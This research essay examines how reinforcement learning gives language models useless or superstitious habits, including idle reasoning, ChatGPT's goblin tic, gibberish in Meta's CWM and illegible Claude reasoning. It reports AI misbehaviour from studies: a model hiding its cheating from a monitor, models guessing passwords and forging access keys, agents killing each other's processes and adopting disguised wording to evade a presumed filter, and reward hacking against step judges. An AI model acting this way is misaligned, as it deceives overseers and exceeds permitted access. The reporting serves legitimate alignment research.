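The computer scientist Pavel Izmailov, who works with Anthropic's reasoning team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts current training encourages models to reason faithfully. The results on the 40 tasks partly support his doubt, but they came from small models that had no earlier reward training for reasoning. On problems too hard to solve in one step, a model that writes nonsense is more likely to get the answer wrong.

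### Reasoning copied from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Stechly, Kambhampati and others trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, and deliberately gave some of the models irrelevant reasoning to learn from. In the normal version of the training data, each of the 500,000 examples contained a maze, a step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm solving it, and the resulting path. In the swapped version, each maze was followed by the search record of a different maze and then its own correct path.

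This stage was imitation, with no reward. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes, rewarding correct paths. They did this with two styles of maze, one with a single route between any two points and one with open spaces and loops. The table gives results on new mazes of the same style.

| Maze style and search records | Correct paths after imitation | Correct paths after reward |
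|---|---|---|
| Single-route, no records | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Single-route, correct records | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Single-route, swapped records | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| Open, correct records | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Open, swapped records | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on swapped records did better than those trained on correct ones, even though they never produced a search record that was valid for the maze they were solving. Reward training raised their accuracy almost to the maximum, but their records remained invalid. In models trained on correct records of open mazes, the share of correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4% during reward training. On single-route mazes, it stayed close to 98%.

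The fall looks so large partly because a single illegal step makes a whole record invalid. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* therefore separates small errors between steps from the soundness of the whole argument. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that outcome reward does little to keep intermediate steps correct when errors in them don't change the answer.

Learning to write records helped even when the records were wrong. A model trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the single-route mazes, more than 70 percentage points below a model trained to write the wrong records. The extra tokens may let a model do computation unrelated to their apparent meaning, in which case writing them would be useful rather than superstitious. Consistency also seems to matter. In a smaller experiment, swapping a few of the records reduced accuracy, but swapping all of them restored it.

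A model that has learned to write such records may also keep writing them where they are pointless. The researchers took a model trained on mazes with a single route and tested it on 100 grids with open space between start and goal. It solved five, and often used all 32,000 tokens it was allowed without reaching an answer. This failure is evidence that a model can keep reasoning uselessly in unfamiliar situations, but not that reward causes this, because the model had learned by imitation.

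### Would a penalty for length remove it?

If idle reasoning persists because it isn't penalized, penalizing it should remove it. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* made this objection, expecting little vestigial reasoning in a model trained with outcome reward and a strong length penalty, and tested on familiar inputs. The essay's examples didn't meet these conditions. In one, from an OpenAI experiment, a monitor penalized a model for mentioning its plan to cheat on programming tasks, and the model learned to write long, apparently honest attempts before cheating anyway.

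The essay's author largely agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but called it a form of process supervision. In the loan task, the penalty would probably lead the model to write no reasoning at all. The author preferred to keep the useless text because it can preserve clues about how the model used to approach a problem. The author also worried that models would learn to pack hidden information into fewer words. Others in the discussion disagreed about whether brevity makes this more likely. Having to choose words carefully may teach a model to choose them deceptively, but longer text gives it more room to hide a message.

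The length penalty is process supervision only in a loose sense, since it applies to the whole attempt and doesn't evaluate individual steps. But it does let GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt is correct. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, four short and four long. Without the penalty, they all get the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them. With even a tiny penalty, the short attempts have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Training then starts to shorten reasoning that it would otherwise have left in place.

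A length penalty doesn't identify which parts of an attempt are useless, however. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes using the model's own probabilities to distinguish essential tokens from redundant ones. Training can still preserve a useful step when the penalty applies to the whole attempt, because attempts without that step fail more often. But if leaving out a step earns a bonus of 0.1, training will tend to remove it unless it raises the chance of success by about ten percentage points.

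Models sometimes learn to reason less when reasoning adds little to their accuracy. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model learned to read several candidate solutions and produce a final answer. Its responses quickly became shorter during reinforcement learning, until it often just repeated the template for its reasoning section. A version trained without reasoning was only slightly less accurate. This result would count against the essay's argument if nothing in the training favoured short responses.

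Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three kinds of length pressure on three models. One cut off any attempt that exceeded a limit, another penalized departures from a target length given in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct attempts for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. All training used competition maths.

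The models could often write much less without becoming harder to understand. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had other models read the reasoning and predict how the trained model would answer a similar question. With the reward for relative shortness, Qwen3-8B wrote 65% less, yet its reasoning became slightly more useful for these predictions. But the reasoning became less useful in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method, mostly because the model's answers had become less consistent.

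The experiment doesn't quite test the objection, because it didn't measure whether the remaining steps were necessary. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the model with and without a length penalty, delete reasoning steps from both, and see how often the answers changed.

Moderately shortening a model's reasoning did little to hide the influence of a misleading hint in a medical question, but heavy shortening could hide it. When Qwen3-8B gave the answer suggested by the hint, a monitor judged that its reasoning had ignored the hint in 6% of cases before length training and in 40% under the tightest length target. The model had stopped mentioning the hint and gave a medical argument for the same answer; it had not invented a code.

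Earlier experiments had mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann and colleagues found a length penalty made reasoning harder to monitor in simple tasks, while MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from penalizing the number of words. But some of MacDermott's models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter misses most of them.

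## Odd habits observed in released models

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew what they had rewarded. When people notice an odd habit in a released model, they usually have to guess at the reward behind it. OpenAI could examine both the habit and the reward when its models kept mentioning goblins.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI checked because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked for both words to be included. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the words may still have been rare. The company was not especially worried at the time.

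Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time goblins appeared mostly in answers written with ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions called for playful language and warned against self-seriousness. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers.

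The instructions explain part of this, since a model asked to be whimsical may mention goblins without any special training. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited data sets.

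The habit did earn reward in one setting, so it came from a flaw in the reward and not from chance reinforcement. The other words on OpenAI's list support this. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Chance reinforcement could have made a tic of any word, so a group of such similar words is more likely to come from a reward for whimsy.

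The audit doesn't establish exactly what the reward favoured. Answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and that style may have earned the reward while the word only accompanied it, as humming accompanied checking in the earlier example. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again. Either way, the word was systematically linked to the reward.

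### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only to Nerdy answers, but mentions of goblins became more common in other answers too. During training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, as one would expect if training strengthened a general tendency to mention creatures. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its probability by about 2.7, whether the word initially appears in one answer in 100 or one in 10,000. Mentions of goblins could therefore grow at the same rate everywhere and still be far more common in Nerdy answers.

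The spread of goblin mentions is a failure of generalization, but it differs from the web searches in the tagging experiment, which the model made because it saw a misleading tag. The model mentioned goblins even when the instructions that had accompanied the reward were missing.

A habit can also pass from one model to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful answers or reasoning, and mix them into training data. A later model then learns to imitate this text, including any phrases that contributed nothing to its success, so it can pick up a habit without ever being rewarded for it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate.

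OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers because the instructions that brought out most of them were gone. OpenAI had not retrained the model, so this was not extinction of the learned habit. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. It may have learned the habit by imitating answers that mentioned them, or the old reward may still have been in use for part of its training.

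OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The instruction does not change the model's weights, so removing it can bring the goblins back.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a habit that training rewards had encouraged. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. These tasks favoured attempts that guessed common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys. Anthropic then tested its models on login screens in other computer tasks, where it had not seen this problem during training. Every model guessed passwords in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried more drastic ways around the restrictions about 20% of the time.

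Anthropic concluded that the habit had generalized, and it removed the faulty tasks from later training. But when every model scores 100%, the test can't show how much the faulty reward contributed. A model might guess passwords at a login screen even without that reward, and checking this would require testing a copy trained without the faulty tasks.

### Gibberish that happened to succeed

Models trained heavily on rewards sometimes write reasoning that nobody can follow. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes passages that repeat words such as "illusions" and "disclaim" more than ten times. Chance reinforcement is a more serious possibility here, and the best evidence for it comes from Meta.

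*CWM* (2025) is Meta's report on its Code World Model, an open model for programming. Gibberish usually lowered the model's reward and became less common early in reinforcement learning. It could increase again later, because training reinforced attempts that succeeded despite containing gibberish. Meta saw this especially in software-engineering tasks, where an attempt could last 128 turns and 131,000 tokens but received a single reward at the end.

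Two of Meta's choices may have mattered. First, Meta rewarded whole attempts, in groups of eight. In these tasks, an attempt earned 1 if it passed the hidden tests and usually −1 if it failed. Meta's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. If one of eight equally long attempts succeeds and the other seven earn −1, every token in the success gets an advantage of +1.75, including any gibberish, and every token in the failures gets −0.25. Second, Meta dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty would have pulled gibberish back towards its original level.

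Meta stopped the increase in gibberish by rejecting every attempt that contained a suspicious token. A token counted as suspicious if it was among the rarest in the model's vocabulary and the model had given it a probability below about one in 950,000. Choosing at random from the whole vocabulary would give each token a probability more than seven times as high.

This is useful evidence because Meta changed the training as well as observing the habit's growth. The filter discarded both successful and failed attempts that contained gibberish, so it removed penalties along with rewards. Since the habit stopped growing, the rewards had probably had the larger effect.

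However, *CWM* covers all this in a few sentences and doesn't report how often attempts succeeded with and without gibberish. Meta interprets the rare tokens as a sign that the model was choosing its words more randomly, and a more random attempt at a hard problem may occasionally find a solution that the usual approach misses. The gibberish would then have accompanied success without causing it, like the humming.

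As a related precaution, Meta removed any maths problem that the model had solved in all 32 attempts without written reasoning, partly to avoid rewarding bad reasoning that came before a memorized answer.

### Invented jargon in Claude

In October 2025, a commenter on 1a3orn's essay who had studied illegible reasoning said that DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 produced it, and that QwQ did so to a lesser extent. As far as the commenter knew, Anthropic's models were the only ones that didn't.

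For its June 2026 *System Card* on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used older Claude models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In a few kinds of task, long attempts drifted into invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The model typically went back to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

The worst examples came from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most long attempts at it started out understandable and gradually became incomprehensible. In the transcript that Anthropic prints, hyphens join nearly everything, rows of skulls interrupt the text, and the model swears in German. Yet some of it makes sense as notes on a game of solitaire. The model seems to record that three cards have filled all the spare spaces. Elsewhere it lists four cards that would need a space at the same time, followed by the word "FOUR"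 and four skulls, presumably because that line of play could not succeed.

The finished model's reasoning was denser than that of earlier models and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible. Some people who tried it before release also found its writing dense and hard to follow, so the style may have spread beyond the reasoning. In September, Anthropic reported that illegible and unfaithful reasoning was slightly more common in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less common than in Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The problem has therefore not become steadily worse with each release.

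### What the strange words might be for

The repeated words may be useless leftovers that training strengthened just because they came before a success. 1a3orn compares the model to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that language models tend to repeat themselves anyway, which gives training many repetitions it could strengthen this way.

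Compression is another explanation. A model under pressure to be brief might drop words and invent abbreviations. In the OpenAI experiment with a monitor, the model left out words such as "the" and "is". *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that long attempts sometimes ran out of room or time and so earned no reward, which would have favoured shorter sentences.

But brevity does not explain why a model would write the same word several times in a row. The same author makes this point in a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, about the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. The author compares this to language drift, in which wording changes because nothing keeps it the same. Even text that looks like shorthand may not be efficient, because the model could be copying the look of human shorthand.

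Meta's results also count somewhat against compression as an explanation for the gibberish. In coding contests and maths, Meta penalized long answers early in training, so a correct answer of 36,000 tokens initially earned 0 while a short correct one earned 1. Meta describes no such penalty for software engineering, where gibberish was most likely to increase. The cap on the length of an attempt could still have put some pressure on the model to be brief there.

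The odd words could also be a useful private vocabulary. 1a3orn cites o3 writing "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning. If many words shifted like this, they could form a working language that outsiders can't read. One reader objected that "watchers" has its ordinary meaning here, which seems right. The card-puzzle notes are a better example because they appear to keep track of the game, although the skulls and swearing add little.

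1a3orn suggests that strange text could help a model even if it means nothing, by putting distance between the model and an approach that isn't working. In one transcript, the model repeats a few words many times, writes that it is going insane, decides to step back and returns to the task. It may instead have been stuck in a loop and got out by luck.

These explanations predict different results if researchers alter the text. 1a3orn predicts what would happen if researchers deleted the text and it was either a private vocabulary or useless leftovers. The other predictions follow from the same reasoning.

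| What the odd text is | Accuracy after deleting it | Accuracy after replacing it with filler of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Private vocabulary or compressed notes | Falls a lot | Falls a lot |
| Useless leftovers | Falls little or not at all | Falls little or not at all |
| A break, or extra room to compute | Falls | Falls little or not at all |

The commenter who had studied illegible reasoning expected a small drop, because models may have come to rely slightly on meaningless words. But as with the loan test, a small drop could occur just because the edited text was unfamiliar to the model.

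According to DeepSeek's report, quoted by the same commenter, R1 mixed languages in its reasoning until the company added a reward for keeping to one. The added reward slightly reduced performance, and the reason is similarly ambiguous: mixing languages may have helped a little, but a second reward can also lower performance just by competing with the first.

### Habits from other stages of training

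Some strange wording may have little to do with the reward for correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, Meta trained its model to imitate worked reasoning, some of it from datasets that relied on DeepSeek-R1, and put a special marker in front of each passage. When reinforcement learning began with the same marker, the reasoning was long and improved slowly. With a new marker, the responses were shorter and more varied at the start, and the final performance was significantly better. So part of the model's reasoning style came from imitation and depended on the marker.

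The odd language also doesn't seem to be mainly a way of hiding something. On tests such as SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a secret side task, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at concealing its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning, even though Mythos 5's reasoning was harder to understand.

One exception involved several Mythos 5 agents that were working on maths problems. They had accidentally been given the same workspace and began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was reading their reasoning and reacting to certain keywords, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Changing their words could not have prevented the shutdowns if the other agents were responsible. This looks like a superstition, but the agents formed it by misreading a situation,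 and Anthropic doesn't suggest that they had learned it from reward.

### What only training records can show

Outsiders can watch a released model to find out how common a habit is, where it appears and whether the next model has it too, but they can't tell from this whether reward ever depended on the habit. The 175% increase in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" would have looked the same if the word had become more common by chance, or if the model had imitated text full of goblins. OpenAI knew where to look because the word was concentrated in Nerdy answers, but it needed the scored answers from training to identify the reward.

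Successive models are also poor evidence of whether a habit arose by chance. Checking whether different learners pick up different habits, as with the pigeons, takes repeated training runs, and users normally see the result of only one. When GPT-5.5 repeats a habit of GPT-5.4, it is hardly an independent case, because the new model may have learned from the old one's answers.

Anthropic could investigate the card-puzzle jargon as OpenAI investigated the goblins, by comparing the rewards of attempts with and without jargon on the same deal. The attempts would have to be of similar length, because the jargon appears mainly in long ones. If the jargon attempts won more often, researchers could restart them from the point where the jargon began, make the model continue in plain English in half of the cases, and see whether it won less often. They could also repeat the last part of the training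 several times from the same saved copy. If luck had produced the skulls, some of the new copies should not use them.

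## What denser feedback changes

The gibberish in Meta's model and the idle reasoning in the loan model both persisted when rewards covered a whole attempt. The obvious remedy is more feedback, which developers can provide by rewarding more of the attempts, rewarding sooner after a useful action, or scoring individual steps. Each change should weaken a different kind of false contingency but can also introduce a new one.

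### Rewarding more attempts

Rewarding more attempts makes GRPO depend less on lone successes, so lucky coincidences should matter less, especially early in training. Frequent success strengthens people's illusions of control, but a baseline largely prevents that effect in a program.

Making reward more frequent can lower or raise the share that goes to wrong answers, depending on how developers do it. Suppose a model solves 2% of its problems, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its failed attempts. About a third of the rewarded attempts are then wrong. If the developers switch to easier problems that the model solves half the time, and the checker's error rate stays the same, only about 1% of rewarded attempts are wrong. If they keep the hard problems and loosen the checker until it accepts 5% of failed attempts, 71% of rewarded attempts are wrong, and the model learns to produce whatever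 the checker accepts.

Training can collapse quickly when the reward is flawed. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the checker marked some long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that needs no answer key because it treats the consensus of 16 attempts as the correct answer. The model improved at first, but after 150 steps it collapsed into giving the same wrong answer every time, which earned full marks.

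### Rewarding sooner

A reward that arrives sooner after the *useful* action leaves less time for irrelevant actions before the reward, such as the walk to the corner in Invest. But quick reward after a useless press seemed to keep people pressing in Catania and Cutts's experiment.

Designers often reward milestones on the way to the goal. The danger is that an agent collects the milestone rewards and never finishes, like the skating players who stayed on the wall for its bonus. Potential-based shaping is a way to add early rewards without this problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the situation is and is zero once the episode ends. The reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

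r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward and γ is the discount on later rewards, which we set to 1. Progress earns a bonus and losing ground costs the same amount, so going round in circles earns nothing. The skating players would have received a bonus for reaching the wall and paid it back on leaving, with nothing for staying there.

Suppose an agent with a search tool has to say where a film's director was born. We use its chance of success as the potential, which starts at 0.40.

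| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the director's name | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Search for the film's box-office takings | 0.60 | 0 |
| Search for the director's birthplace | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Give the correct answer | Episode over | 1 − 0.90 = +0.10 |

The shaped rewards add up to 0.60, which is the original reward of 1 minus the starting potential of 0.40. Every other attempt at the question loses the same 0.40, so the designer's choice of values for Φ doesn't change the best policy.

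That guarantee also limits what shaping can do about superstitions. If the box-office search makes no difference to the outcome, attempts with and without it earn the same total reward both before and after shaping. Shaping also preserves any flaw in the final reward. Shaping has no effect on a method that adds up the rewards and compares whole attempts, as GRPO normally does, because subtracting 0.40 from every attempt in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The guarantee covers only the best policy, which a training run of limited length may never reach, and a poor choice of Φ could mislead the agent for long enough to establish a habit.

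### Scoring individual steps

Scoring each step can stop idle steps from sharing the credit for a success, depending on what the score measures. The table shows the same attempt scored in three ways, assuming that half the attempts in its GRPO group succeeded.

| Step | GRPO with outcome reward | Judge of correctness | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the director's name | +1 | Correct | +0.20 |
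| Search for the box-office takings | +1 | Correct | 0 |
| Search for the birthplace | +1 | Correct | +0.30 |
| Answer | +1 | Correct | +0.10 |

The judge can be a person, a language model or a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program that checks each step against a declared specification, which avoids relying on a model's judgment. But a step can be correct and still unnecessary, so to discourage the box-office search, the judge has to assess whether the step was needed, as GPT-5 Nano did for tool calls in the tagging experiment.

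Only the last column gives the useless search no credit. In practice nobody knows these chances, so researchers estimate them by training a second model to predict success or by replaying the attempt with a different action.

### Critics that predict success

A critic is a model that learns to predict the eventual reward from what has happened so far. An action gets credit if the prediction rises after it and blame if the prediction falls. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary critics can tell good actions from bad ones. The researchers sampled several actions from the same point, played each one out several times, and compared the results with the critic's ranking of the actions. In household tasks and web shopping, the ranking got worse the further the decision was from the end, until it was close to guessing. Early decisions are also where a late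 reward gives the least information about which action mattered.

Liu and colleagues' own method, SCALE, trains the critic to predict the chance of completing the task as well as the reward. It gives the success predictions less weight when they have been inaccurate. If pₜ is the predicted chance of success before action t, the action's success credit is

(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + λ(pₜ₊₂ − pₜ₊₁) + λ²(pₜ₊₃ − pₜ₊₂) + …

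where λ is between 0 and 1 and the last prediction is replaced by the actual result. With λ at 0, only the immediate change counts, and an accurate critic would reproduce the last column of the table. With λ at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final result minus pₜ. The box-office search then gets 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for a success it did nothing to bring about.

A low λ should therefore protect best against superstition, but only if the critic's predictions are accurate. On BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, a Qwen3-8B agent scored 51.75% with multi-step credit, 46.25% with no success credit, and 39.75% with λ at 0, which relies on the immediate change. The agent probably did worst with λ at 0 because of errors in the critic's step-by-step predictions.

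With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method completed 83.8% of the web-shopping tasks, 4.1 percentage points more than the best alternative. Episodes also got shorter, falling from 27.6 steps to 19.1 on household tasks. This could mean the agent took fewer needless actions, but Liu and colleagues did not count those. The drop may also reflect fewer failures, since failed attempts tend to run longer.

### Replaying the same moment

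Counterfactual comparison, the replay with a substitute action by which Zhang defines credit, measures an action's effect more directly. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the average difference in reward is

P(success | action, at this point) − P(success | substitute, at this point)

This is ΔP, the contingency itself, measured at one moment of the task.

An action's measured value depends on the substitute it is compared with. Suppose that after learning the director's name, the agent searches for the birthplace half the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases. Otherwise it guesses and succeeds in 30%. Its overall chance of success is 60%, so the birthplace search is worth +0.30 compared with the agent's usual behaviour and +0.60 compared with guessing. Zhang therefore asks researchers to state which substitute they used and how the agent behaved afterwards. Feeding the same text back into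 the model is not enough to recreate the moment if, for example, the agent has since changed files. Zhang treats judges and critics as proxies for this measurement until someone has calibrated them against it.

The box-office search leaves the chance of success at 60%, but two separate replays, one with the search and one without, would still end differently 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The useless search would then get credit or blame by coincidence. This is adventitious reinforcement, caused here by the comparison that was supposed to prevent it.

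*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem with TWICE, a method that replaces one turn and then reuses the original random numbers for the later turns. A language model combines these numbers with its probabilities to choose each token, so the original and altered versions tend to end the same way unless the replaced turn mattered. Among decisions with almost no effect, the correlation between the two versions was 0.72, which would reduce the 48% disagreement in our example to about 13%.

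They trained agents based on Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions using a fixed collection of documents. To check the credit each method assigned, they estimated the true value of 1,036 decisions from 128 replays each.

| Method | Credit with the wrong sign | Average score on seven question sets |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, same credit for the whole attempt | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| CRR, one replay with independent luck | 21.7% | 40.3% |
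| VinePPO, independent replays before and after each turn | 18.6% | 40.8% |
| TWICE, one replay with shared luck | 6.9% | 42.7% |

The wrong-sign figures cover only decisions that changed the chance of success by at least five percentage points, so they leave out the useless actions that matter most for superstition. The tie rate between the two versions is better evidence about those actions. TWICE's pairs tied 71% of the time, compared with 48% for CRR, so useless actions probably received less accidental credit in TWICE.

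A tie does not discourage a useless action, though. TWICE adds its credit to GRPO's, so GRPO still reinforces a useless search in a successful attempt. Dropping the GRPO part lowered the average score by one point. Surio and colleagues also tried deducting 0.05 of the reward for every search. Skipping a useless search then scored higher than making it, instead of tying, and the agent's average fell from 2.41 searches per question to 1.92.

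Established habits pose a further problem for TWICE because it takes its substitute actions from the agent's own policy. As training went on, the share of substitutes identical to the original action rose from 5.2% to 29.4%. If an agent always performed a ritual, nearly every substitute would be the ritual too, so someone would have to make the agent leave it out.

The method also needs tools that can repeat their results exactly, which a live web search may not do. It gives credit to whole turns, so a sentence that contributes nothing still gets credit if it is in the same turn as a useful search.

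### Faulty steps behind correct answers

Higher scores don't show that an agent has stopped taking useless or faulty steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured both scores and faulty steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on school maths, and people checked solutions with correct answers for mistakes. In the main comparison, 12.4% of these solutions contained a faulty step when the model was trained on final answers, against 3.8% when it was trained with feedback on steps. Results from a third version of the model suggest a different interpretation of this gap.

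| Training | Correct answers with a faulty step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then reward for final answers | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then selection of steps by a judge | 3.8% | 12.9% |

In every row, a learned judge also helped choose the final solution from 96 candidates. Once the model had imitated human solutions, step feedback made no visible difference to the share of faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process feedback, so their conclusion that sound reasoning needs some process feedback still stands, but that feedback need not be a reward for each step. The raters disagreed often enough to make each figure uncertain by several points.

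*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), often cited in favour of process rewards, found that judges trained on step-by-step labels outperformed judges trained on final answers, regardless of the amount of training data. But it compared the judges, not agents trained with them, and an agent can learn to exploit weaknesses even in a good judge.

More recently, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B on competition maths, basing the reward either on whether the answer was correct or on a judge's score for the whole solution, using criteria written for each problem. They were especially interested in "miracle steps", where a solution jumps to the correct answer without deriving it. When they made the model answer immediately, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of problems with miracle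 steps, compared with 63% of problems with other faults. The model had probably memorized many of these answers. In such cases, outcome reward reinforces the reasoning even though the answer came from memory, which is close to superstition.

| Fault in solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Missing check that an operation is allowed | 232 | 113 |
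| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model trained on rubrics also found at least one correct and sound solution for 62.6% of the problems in a 2024 competition, up from 26.7%. Harmless errors became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that give more opportunities for mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and identified the faults, so the trained model may have learned to meet Gemini's particular standards, although a human check found no bias towards its solutions.

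In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) got a more awkward result with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Their step reward was the share of steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. They measured accuracy on 1,319 school maths problems and examined the reasoning on 45 of them.

| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning, out of 45 | Average difference from the reference length, in steps |
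|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 18 | 3.6 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 27 | 3.5 |

Their abstract describes the reasoning under step rewards as more valid and closer to the reference length, but the detailed results show the opposite. Step rewards alone produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, which was also wordy and sometimes repeated steps. The difference between 18 and 10 valid solutions could be chance (p is about 0.07), but the difference between 10 and 27 is too large to be. A small reward for the final answer seems to have limited these problems. The relationship was not simple, though, because the opposite mixture, with only 10% of the weight on steps, had the lowest accuracy of any trained version, at 49.3%.

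### Learning what the judge prefers

If a judge gives high scores to confident wording or extra detail, an agent trained on those scores learns a real contingency, because those features do earn reward. The resulting habits can look as pointless as superstitions, but like ChatGPT's goblins, they come from the reward itself.

Cheng and colleagues' judge gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to wrong calculations. Suppose an attempt contains three plans scored 0.9 each and one wrong calculation scored −0.5, for a total of 2.2. Adding another plan raises the total to 3.1, and leaving out the calculation raises it to 3.6. Their model learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed almost immediately.

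They fixed this by scoring an attempt by its worst step. The attempt in the illustration would get −0.5 however many plans it contained, so adding more would not raise its score. Training on step scores then matched the results of training on correct answers with about 30% as many training steps. Adding a reward for correct answers, at a tenth of the usual amount, produced their best model. Models still learned other ways to exploit the scoring, such as reducing their answers to a single step or none.

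Rahman and colleagues saw how the formula itself can create needless steps. One of their rewards was

0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × overall verdict

The model learned to split simple arithmetic into tiny steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. If one step is wrong in each version, the longer solution scores only about 0.01 more, but GRPO magnifies even a difference that small when attempts are otherwise equal. Another formula divided the step reward by the number of steps, and the model put its whole solution into one step. When the researchers left out the formatting rules, models added an unrelated problem they could solve to the end of their answers. The judge gave these answers full marks while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

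Longer training can bring out such tricks after an apparently good start. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques eventually began repeating the same ones. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained agents on step scores alone. The agents scored above 0.9 with under 4% of their answers correct, and style accounted for about 43% of the gain in reward.

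Judges can still be useful with formatting rules in place. Under these rules, a model trained with Rahman and colleagues' best judge averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for correct answers. The judge checked every step but gave a single verdict on the whole solution, and every token received the same reward. The result therefore supports using a more careful outcome reward but provides little evidence about step-by-step credit. On the three tests where they compared the two, a version that gave credit only to steps whose assessment agreed with the verdict scored 44.0%, against 41.1% for the single-verdict version.

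*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the judge's influence by adjusting its step scores according to whether the final answer was correct, to stop wrong attempts from earning reward just for being fluent. This gives less protection against padding in correct answers, because a judge that favours unnecessary detail can still reinforce it.
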